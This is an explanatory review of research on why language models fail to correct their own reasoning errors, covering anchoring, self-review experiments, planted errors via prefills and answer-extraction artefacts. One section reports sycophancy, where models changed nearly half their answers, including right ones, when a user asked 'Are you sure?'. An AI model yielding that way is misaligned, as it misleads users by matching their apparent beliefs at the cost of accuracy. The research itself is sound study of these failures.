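# Anchoring, confirmation bias and failed self-correction in language model reasoning

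## How a language model writes, checks and revises an answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it checks and revises its answers the same way. The checking often fails. A model may keep a wrong first answer when a user asks for a second look, build on a false step earlier in its working, or repeat the original mistake while checking. Psychologists have described similar patterns in people. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number or answer on later judgement, and confirmation bias is the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes or reading evidence in its favour. Whether these terms apply to a language model depends partly on how the model produces a second opinion.

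A simple arithmetic problem can serve as an example. A café buys 6 boxes of 12 cups, 15 cups break, and the café sells the rest for £2 each. How much money does it receive from the sales? The correct working is 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 15 = 57, then 57 × 2 = 114, so the answer is £114. Suppose a model writes 67 instead of 57 in the second step and ends at £134.

### One token at a time

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one forward pass, a single run of calculation through the layers of the network, the model takes in every token so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling procedure then picks one. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token; at higher temperatures it draws at random, so that less probable tokens sometimes come out. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the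 next forward pass on the longer text. For a prompt x and a reply y₁ … yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Engineers call this autoregressive generation. Every factor after the first depends on tokens that the model has already written.

Suppose that after "72 − 15 =" the network gives 57 a probability of 0.9 and 67 a probability of 0.03. About one draw in thirty puts 67 into the text, and every later forward pass then has 67 in its input, with no record in the text that 57 was thirty times as probable. Ordinary generation also can't delete text. The model can write that 67 should have been 57, but later passes take in both the error and the correction.

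G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that during pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts text from a fixed collection, and its predictions do not affect what it sees next. When it generates text, its outputs become its inputs, so it can reason from a wrong number in its own working just as it would from one in the question. Some researchers use the term "self-delusion" for a model treating its own output as evidence about the world.

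### Role labels and prefills

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with role labels that mark the source of each part. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the usual roles: system for instructions, user for input from outside, assistant for the model's own earlier output and reasoning, and tool for the results of tool calls.

The label on a turn shows who the developer says wrote it. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the interface developers use to call the company's Claude models, describes stateless conversations, in which the developer sends the earlier turns with each new request. The developer can therefore write an assistant turn by hand. If the request ends with an unfinished assistant turn, called a prefill, the model's reply continues from exactly where that turn stops. In the page's example, the user asks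 for the Greek name of the Sun and gives three options, and the developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (", leaving the model to supply a letter.

Developers use prefills to control format. Experimenters use them to put a wrong step into the model's own turn and watch what follows. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguish three places for the inserted text: partway through the reasoning, in the first 25 words or so of the visible answer, or in a complete earlier turn that the model never wrote. (The last stretches the word, since the model answers a new user message and does not pick up a half-finished sentence.)

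Some Claude models reject prefills with an error, and an older Anthropic guide said prefills could not be used with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Researchers therefore tend to run planted-error experiments on open models, which accept any input. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives this as the reason for testing mostly open models. As a result, much of the evidence on planted errors comes from models other than the most widely used commercial ones.

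### Reasoning traces and reasoning models

The three lines of working in the café sum are a short reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text that a model writes before giving an answer. Researchers first obtained such traces by prompting. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that asking a model to think step by step was enough to improve its results, and that developers later began to train models to reason at length. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Companies have published little about this training. Of the four reasoning models that the paper names as examples, only DeepSeek-R1 came with implementation details.

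*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the simplest version, R1-Zero. The company gave a pretrained model problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 replies to each problem, with its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. A rule-based checker scored the final answer, and a smaller rule checked the format. The training algorithm then computed each reply's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 replies solve the café sum and earn one point and the other 12 earn nothing, the correct replies have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

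On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, although nobody had written examples of reflection for it to copy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now often use this kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

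This scheme does not score the individual steps. If the model writes 67, corrects the mistake and ends at £114, it scores as well as if it had made no mistake. If it rechecks 67, accepts it and ends at £134, it scores nothing for accuracy. The training therefore favours checks that correct a wrong answer, but it rewards a check that verifies nothing just as much when the first answer was already right.

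### Revision within a reply and revision in a second turn

A reasoning model can revise its answer before it finishes replying. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often the answer changes. They had a language model mark each point in a reasoning trace where a candidate answer appears, and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

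The 90% is less damning than it sounds, because it includes correct answers that the model checked and rightly kept. The accuracy figures are more informative. Text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Kang and colleagues call a reflection "confirmatory" if it keeps the answer, whether the model looked hard for an error and found none or never looked.

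A model can also revise its answer in a second turn, after the reply is complete. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the model answer a question, then asked it in separate messages to review its answer for problems and to answer the original question again with the review in context. Many later experiments use a similar sequence. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) similarly distinguishes generation-time correction, which happens while the model is writing, from post-hoc correction, which starts from a finished output.

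The timing of a revision is separate from the information it uses. Huang and colleagues define intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to fix its answer using only its own capabilities. External feedback is information from a person, a tool, a test or another model. The word "self-correction" alone does not show whether a study is about intrinsic self-correction or correction with external feedback. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) uses it for any refinement of a response by language models after training, with or without outside tools.

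Experiments can also give the model external information without anyone noticing. In some early experiments, researchers checked the model's answer against the answer key after every round and stopped once it was correct. The model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. Although the model received no explicit hint, being asked again implied that its last answer was wrong.

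### A model's own errors and planted errors

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. For a language model, that rule is the distribution over next tokens. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls training text on-policy when the current model generated it and off-policy when it came from anywhere else. The same terms apply to mistakes, so an incorrect 67 is on-policy if the model generated it and off-policy if an experimenter typed it into a prefill.

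Most people who worry about uncorrected errors worry about on-policy errors, the ones a model makes itself, because users encounter those. These errors are hard to study experimentally because they cluster where the model is weak, differ from one model to the next, and rarely occur on easy problems. Tsui adds that failure to correct them is ambiguous, since a model that could not subtract in the first place may be unable to recognise the bad subtraction afterwards. An experimenter who plants an error can choose what it is and where it appears, and can show the identical line to a dozen models or present it under different role labels.

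Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested recovery only on questions that a model had already answered correctly on its own, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for any failure. They cut the model's reasoning short, inserted the opening of its reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. The inserted text falls between on-policy and off-policy because the same model wrote it, but for another problem.

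Tests that plant errors have a limitation, because models do not treat foreign text quite like their own. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts, and each model's predictions were more concentrated on a few tokens when it had written the reply itself than when any of the others had. Wang and colleagues inserted passages arguing against preferences that a model had stated consistently, such as independent games over blockbusters. When the passages were in an imitation reasoning block and Claude Opus 4.5 was asked afterwards whether any of the text was foreign, it reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% (chance is 50%) and never labelled its own text as foreign. Its final position drifted away from the inserted one in 48.6% of those cases, often without any mention of the insertion. These were questions of taste, with no error to find. Still, a planted error may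 be easier for a model to abandon than one it produced itself, and rates measured on planted errors are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Tsui makes the same reservation about the effect that *Self-Correction Bench* measures.

### One wrong subtraction in four situations

Suppose first that the model continues a reply that already contains the error 72 − 15 = 67. It may multiply 67 by 2 and finish at £134, a correct calculation from a false premise. Or it may stop and write that the difference is 57, which would be intrinsic self-correction within one reply. The text looks the same whether the model sampled 67 or an experimenter inserted it, so anyone reporting such an experiment has to state which happened.

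In another version, a user asks the model to review its finished answer. If the user would have made the same request after a correct answer, any correction is intrinsic and happens in a second turn. If the user writes that a calculator gives 57, the user has supplied external feedback. Writing only that the answer is wrong is also external feedback, but it contains far less information.

Now the user sends the problem, presents the three lines of working as their own, and asks the model for the answer. The question and the error are unchanged, but 67 now appears in the user's message instead of the model's turn. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of errors that a model corrects in the user's message but not in its own turn. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for its cause in the way models generate text. The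 model also starts a new turn when the error is in the user's message, but continues an existing one when the error is its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of the role label.

Finally, someone opens a new session and enters only the problem, so the context no longer contains the 67. One run proves little when sampling is random, but the share of repeated runs that reach £114 shows how well the model can do the sum without an earlier answer present.

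Comparing the four can help explain why a wrong answer goes uncorrected. A model that rarely reaches £114 in a fresh context and accepts 67 from a user probably has a capability limit: it cannot recognise or repair the mistake. If it solves the sum in a fresh context and corrects the user, but leaves 67 uncorrected in its own turn, it has the ability but something about the situation fails to trigger it. This is an activation failure. A third possibility is motivated commitment, a disposition to preserve a conclusion because the model has already reached it. The model would then give weight to whatever supports 67 and discount whatever counts against it. This explanation is harder to test because it would produce the same £134 in the café sum as an activation failure, so telling them apart takes evidence about how the model treats reasons for and against its answer.

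## Asking a model to correct itself without outside feedback

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models reasoned better when asked to review their own answers. Huang and colleagues tested this without giving the models any hint about whether the first answer was right, and accuracy went down. Later work on intrinsic self-correction usually starts from this result, although the models tested are now old.

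After a model's first answer, the team let it review its work and answer again up to twice. The questions were 1,319 school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 answered all of them. To save money, the team gave the other models a random 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

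| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not run |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not run |

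GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions out of 200, so the exact size of the drop means little. Still, every model finished with a lower score than it started with on both of the larger tests. The wording of the request also mattered. When the team asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell by half a point, or one question. Llama-2's accuracy fell under all three wordings.

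### Where the earlier gains came from

Earlier papers had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, but their experiments used the answer key to determine when to stop. The gains returned when Huang and colleagues restored this rule, as the last column of the table shows.

Random guessing with the answer key would raise accuracy on CommonSenseQA almost as much as GPT-3.5's self-correction did with the same key. Each question has five options. Suppose that whenever the key marks GPT-3.5's first answer wrong, a program picks at random from the options not yet tried, up to twice. It would find the right option for half of the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% under the same rule.

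Some other gains came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with constraints, a method called Self-Refine had raised a model's score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its opening prompt did. Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions to the start. The model then scored 81.8 at the first attempt, and revision with the original feedback prompts lowered that to 75.1. (They also found that debate between copies of a model did no better than a majority vote over as many answers.)

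### When a review raises accuracy

Whether a review helps depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, d the share of those right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. After the review, the right answers consist of those that survived, a(1 − d), and those newly repaired, (1 − a)r. Accuracy is therefore

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

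Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a = 0.90, d = 0.03 and r = 0.20. It starts with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. On review, it changes 27 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20 of the wrong ones, which leaves 893 right. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.893, even though the model corrects wrong answers at nearly seven times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

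The review leaves accuracy unchanged when (1 − a)r = ad, or r/d = a/(1 − a). At 50% accuracy, the repair rate r only has to equal the spoiling rate d. At 90% it has to be nine times the spoiling rate, and at GPT-4's 95.5% about 21 times. A strong model's review must therefore spoil very few correct answers to avoid lowering accuracy, and a high repair rate alone is weak evidence that the review helps. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a paper on training models to correct themselves, reports that some methods with high correction rates still had low final accuracy.

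The formula also gives the minimum share of right answers that each model in the table changed to wrong ones. GPT-4 lost four points on GSM8K in the first round, so it must have changed at least 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it fixed any wrong answers. GPT-3.5 must have changed at least about half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA.

### Keeping wrong answers and spoiling right ones

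A review fails if it keeps a wrong answer or replaces a right one. Only keeping a wrong answer resembles anchoring. A model that never changed its answers would have d = 0 and r = 0, and its accuracy would stay the same, so anchoring on the first answer can't explain the drops in accuracy that made this experiment famous.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K 74.7% of the time, but many of those answers were right. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. They add that asking a model to review its answer may itself push it towards a different one, especially on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant.

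In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of failure. They gave six models, the largest being Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions in two formats and allowed up to five rounds of revision. When the models chose from a list of options, they rarely switched, so they kept wrong answers as well as right ones. When they wrote their answers freely, the first round or two corrected many errors, but later rounds increasingly changed right answers to wrong ones. Format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 had switched constantly on the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA.

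Models of that period also gave way very easily when a user questioned them. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks and then sent one of five challenges, whether or not the answer was right. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy dropped by 17%. The wording made a large difference:

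- "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 23.5% of answers.
- "Are you sure?" changed 27.3%.
- "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3%.

The third challenge expresses an opinion, so it isn't a clean test of intrinsic self-correction. Laban and colleagues interpret the results as sycophancy, the tendency to match an answer to what the user seems to believe even when that makes the answer less accurate.

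All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so their changes were not entirely random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about three to one. Because 88.4% of its initial answers were right, it needed a ratio of nearly eight to one to break even, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

### Finding an error and repairing it

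When models fail to correct themselves, they could be failing to notice the error or failing to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and labelled the first wrong step in each trace that had one. Human annotators labelled the traces for four of the puzzles and agreed almost perfectly. Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time.

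When Tyen and colleagues asked models about each step of a trace separately, the models more often reported mistakes in traces that had none. The researchers suspect that each extra question gives the model another chance to report a mistake wrongly. If so, this is one way a careful review could turn right answers into wrong ones.

For the repair test, they used the true location of the error to remove the wrong step and everything after it. They then had PaLM 2 rewrite that step until it differed from the original, with a limit of eight tries, and let the model finish. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers and made between 0% and 11% of the right ones wrong. Right answers could be affected because a trace can contain a mistake and still end at the right answer. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers, so knowing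 the location helped.

Even this much help does not always raise accuracy. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, 43.9% of wrong answers were corrected (r) and 6.7% of right answers were spoiled (d). Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a model's accuracy would rise from 50% to 68.6% but fall from 99% to 92.8%. Accuracy would fall for any model that started above about 87%. These figures are rough because d is based on 3 spoiled traces out of 45.

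The paper concludes that finding errors is the main bottleneck, which seems fair for these models. However, the experimenters deleted the error before PaLM 2 resumed, so the result shows only that the model could often continue correctly from a clean partial trace. That is easier than rejecting a step that is still in the context.

A later experiment suggests a weaker link between identifying errors and correcting them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then asked each model to judge its wrong solutions and, separately, to correct them. Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29.1% of its wrong solutions, although it identified only 10% as wrong. GPT-3.5 identified 82% and corrected 26.8%. Haiku presumably solved some of the problems afresh without identifying an error.

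Li calls the main finding the accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models at 94%, corrected only 16.7% of its errors. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips that they can catch on review. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors and corrected 5, and the confidence intervals for the three models overlap. The models also classified their own errors. Li writes that all three models did worse when told where they had located their own errors, but in the paper's results DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 corrections to 8.

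Li did not ask the models to review their right answers, so the experiment can't show whether a review would have raised overall accuracy. By the break-even formula, DeepSeek-Chat would have lost everything it gained if it had changed 5 of its 470 right answers to wrong ones, whereas GPT-3.5 could have changed 45 of its 332. These figures hold whatever the depth of the errors.

A model that notices something is wrong can also fail by producing a better answer but not adopting it. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture-and-word puzzles, distinguishes this from being unable to produce a better answer. Only the failure to adopt a better answer could involve a commitment to the earlier one, and Tyen and Li's experiments can't identify that failure.

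### More methods, newer models and an open-ended task

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compares correction methods on seven datasets of about 100 questions each, averaging results over models that include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Without outside help, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 91.7%. Reflexion, which is designed to use external tools, lowered it to 67.6% when run without them. Intrinsic self-correction can therefore raise or lower accuracy on the same dataset, depending on the method.

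Asking the models to think step by step brought GSM8K accuracy to 92.0%, slightly above Self-Refine, without any review step. Self-Refine did much better than step-by-step prompting on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA normally offers four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. If Tie and colleagues used it with four options, something other than weak reasoning was probably lowering the accuracy of the first answers, and part of the 22-point gain may have come from fixing that.

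Models with reasoning training seem to benefit less from an added review, though not always. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1, stayed close to its baseline on most datasets, but QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved on most of them.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used an open-ended task. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 in extended thinking mode, to produce trick questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known item from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and it could not copy an existing test item.

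On average, 23% of the items passed at the first attempt. The models then explained what was wrong with the failed items and tried again, and the pass rate rose to 44%. This increase doesn't establish successful self-correction, because the design could raise the pass rate but not lower it. Other language models had already picked out the failures. The experimenters also kept every item that had passed, so d in the formula was zero by construction.

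In 85% of the failed retries, the new item broke the same kind of rule as before, whereas about 75% would be expected if the failures had been drawn at random from the usual mix. One model, o4-mini, wrote that it must not use items from the test, reproduced a famous one anyway, and did the same on the retry. Simply asking for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, and the reasoning models gained no more than the others. The judges agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact rates are uncertain, but much of the improvement seems to come from having a second attempt.

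### When the grader cannot read the answer

All of these accuracy figures depend on how the final answer is extracted from the model's text, which the early papers rarely examined. A program usually does this, and it marks the question wrong if it finds no answer. Suppose a model correctly works out £114 in the café sum but reaches its length limit before stating a final answer. It scores zero, but when asked to review its work, it states £114 and scores one. The benchmark counts this as a correction, although the model had already worked out the right answer the first time.

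Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They ran the same review procedure on four sizes of Qwen3.5 and on Gemma-4-12B, and split each change in accuracy into three parts:

Δ(total) = Δ(content) + Δ(format recovered) + Δ(format lost)

The change in a model's score after it reviews its answers can be split into three parts. The content part comes from questions where the grader could read both the first and the revised answer. The second part comes from questions where it could read only the revised answer, and the third from questions where it could read only the first. Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points from reviewing its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but less than one of those points came from the content part.

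Formatting problems can also make a review look harmful. With prompts that often led to cut-off replies, Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K fell 6.8 points after review, but with clearer prompts and a larger length limit it rose 1.0 point. Formatting accounted for nearly all of the difference.

Some unreadable answers might also have been wrong, so part of the "format" gain could be real repair. To check this, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning text unchanged and restricted the next tokens to digits or option letters, so that every reply ended in a readable answer. Where unreadable answers had been common, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. The remainder may be real repair, or the forced ending may have given the model a small extra chance to reason.

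It is hard to say how far this explains the 2023 results. In September 2024, OpenAI retired the GPT-3.5 version that Huang and colleagues used, so nobody can rerun their tests on it. Their prompts included formatting instructions, and they printed an example in which the model actually abandons a correct answer. Formatting therefore seems unlikely to account for the whole drop in accuracy, but they did not report how many replies were unreadable.

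Once formatting is accounted for, the newer models mostly keep their answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 had changed about a quarter of its answers, while Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B changed less than 1% of the readable ones and Gemma-4-12B changed none. On most of the other question-answering tests, these newer models changed 3% or less. Short trivia questions were an exception, with more changes and a gain of 3 points for the 4B model. The two smallest Qwen models, at 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, still behaved more like GPT-3.5. In five of six tests they changed between 7% and 20% of their answers, which lowered their accuracy. Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points, and the net content change was zero in all five tests, but so many first answers were unreadable that they call this part exploratory.

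So, at least in these mid-sized models, the typical failure has shifted from changing right answers towards keeping wrong ones. The prompt's wording may explain part of the shift, because Chen and colleagues told the models to keep the answer if they found no error. They also ran Qwen and Gemma with thinking modes switched off. None of these studies covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026.

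Keeping a wrong answer doesn't prove anchoring, either. Chen and colleagues always took the most probable token, so a model that solved the problem again from scratch could easily repeat the same mistake without being influenced by its first answer. Separating anchoring from a repeated mistake requires an experiment that changes the earlier answer but keeps the question the same.

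## Anchoring on a given number and on one's own first answer

Psychologists have long run experiments that vary a value people see before answering the same question. In the best-known one, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel stop on a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) recounts that the median estimate was 25% when the number was 10 and 45% when it was 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this pull towards a starting value anchoring.

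The usual measure is the anchoring index. It compares the estimates of a group that saw a high anchor with those of a group that saw a low one:

index = (mean estimate with high anchor − mean estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If one group sees 200 and gives a mean estimate of 420, while another sees 1,000 and gives 620, the index is (620 − 420)/(1,000 − 200) = 0.25. The index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Some researchers use medians instead of means. Tversky and Kahneman's medians give 20/55, or about 0.36.

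A positive index doesn't by itself show a bias, because some numbers deserve weight. Suppose each final estimate is a weighted average of the person's own estimate e and the anchor a:

final estimate = (1 − w)e + wa

The index then equals w. In the example, both groups behave as if their own estimate were about 493 and they gave the anchor a quarter of the weight. If a wheel picked the anchor, the right weight is zero. If the anchor is a colleague's honest guess, with errors independent of one's own and three times their variance, the right weight is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. An index of 0.25 is therefore an error with the wheel but good judgement with the colleague. In real settings, anchors are often partly arbitrary and partly informative. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models*, studied anchoring in simulated price negotiations,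 where an opening offer may also carry information about what the other side wants.

### Numerical anchors in language models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent comparison in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, testing eleven models on 100 questions. For 60 of the questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given value (are there more or fewer than 2,500 fjords in Norway?) and then gave a number. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, and then asked for a quantity such as the weight of a pelican. The team usually collected 100 answers per condition.

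A higher-or-lower question counted as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. A slot-machine question counted if the difference was significant and the average change was more than 20%. By these rules, between 22% and 61% of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The average index on the higher-or-lower questions ran from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B. The paper gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual human range, and six of the eleven models fell within or above it.

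These figures probably overstate anchoring in ordinary use, since the team chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to know and that elicited the effect. They also took the absolute value of each index, so chance differences in either direction raise the average. Some movement towards the anchor may also be reasonable, because asking whether there are more than 2,500 fjords implies that 2,500 is a sensible order of magnitude. The slot-machine questions avoid this problem, and the stronger models were much less affected by them. GPT-4o was anchored on 13% of the slot-machine questions and 37% of the others.

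Valencia-Clavijo tested six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on variations of the United Nations question. Instead of sampling answers, he computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the probability-weighted average. Moving the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the typical estimate by 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The higher anchor still mostly raised estimates when he used other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, although Llama-2-7B's estimates sometimes fell.

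### Whether reasoning reduces anchoring

In Huang, Bie and colleagues' comparison, the two reasoning models were anchored least often, Qwen3-235B in thinking mode on 22% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%. But GPT-4o, without reasoning training, was anchored on only 27%, and most of the models that did worse were far smaller, so size could account for much of the difference.

The team also tried to induce reasoning in two smaller models by having them set a standard for rethinking the question before they answered. The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but went from 40.0% to 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving the models an extra turn to refine their answers raised the shares above their original levels, to 38.4% for Llama and 48.0% for Qwen.

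*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) used better-matched models and found no reliable benefit from more reasoning. Kraishan gave seven models from four families 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in the feature meant to cause the bias. Where possible, he compared the same model with thinking on and off. He requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many the models used.

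Anchoring appeared in all seven. On average, the anchor moved answers by 0.163 of the length of the response scale, or about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. The standardized effect was very large (d = 1.89), but d here describes variation between models and scenarios, not the size of the movement. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases to run in the same direction as in humans; others, such as confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, tended in the opposite direction. Across all six biases, reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts, by 0.031, but the confidence interval included zero. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens, and a separate test for anchoring also found no reliable trend.

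The length of the models' reasoning varied less than the requested limits did. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits and averaged between about 1,000 and 1,600 tokens. The experiment therefore has little bearing on a model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens. It also used five anchoring scenarios, few enough that it could have missed a modest improvement.

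I think the two studies are compatible. Huang, Bie and colleagues compared different models on factual questions, such as the weight of a pelican, where extra reasoning can help a model recall relevant facts. A management scenario may offer fewer relevant facts to recall. Kraishan's matched comparison is the better test of reasoning itself, and it gives no reason to expect a longer trace to remove an anchor. He found that telling a model to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

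### Where anchoring arises in the network

Two teams have traced the effect inside open models. Huang, Bie and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions and swapped internal values between runs to see which changed the answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, so the team calls anchoring shallow.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that this depends on the model. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones with nine options, including the right answer and both anchors. Each prompt opened with a slot-machine sentence, and a control prompt had a string of X's where the number would be. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for two options:

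m = score(correct answer) − score(anchor)

Anchoring reduces the gap m. The team then ranked the connections between the network's components by how much each contributed to the decrease. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections at their control values, set all the others to their values from the anchored run, and measured how much of the decrease this reversed.

The important connections lay mostly in the earlier layers in two Llama models, in line with the finding of Huang, Bie and colleagues, but in the middle and later layers in two Qwen models. Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections, and connections ranked for one worked nearly as well for the other. A model therefore seems to use the same pathway for low and high anchors. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed which connections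 mattered most, so a repair that works before this training may fail after it.

Owusu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Owusu and Feldman, in which confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while unconfident models gave way even when they were accurate. To see why accuracy need not matter, suppose an anchor triples the odds of the option it suggests. If the model spreads its probability evenly over nine options, the anchor's share rises from 11% to 27%. If the model gives 98% to another option and 1% to the anchor, the anchor's share rises only to about 3%. This is true whether the favoured option is right or wrong, so resistance to an anchor is poor evidence that a model's answer is correct.

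### The model's own first answer as the anchor

Unlike a slot-machine number, a model's first answer comes from the model's own knowledge. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much seeing that answer affects the model's final choice, beyond the effect of that knowledge. Their main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

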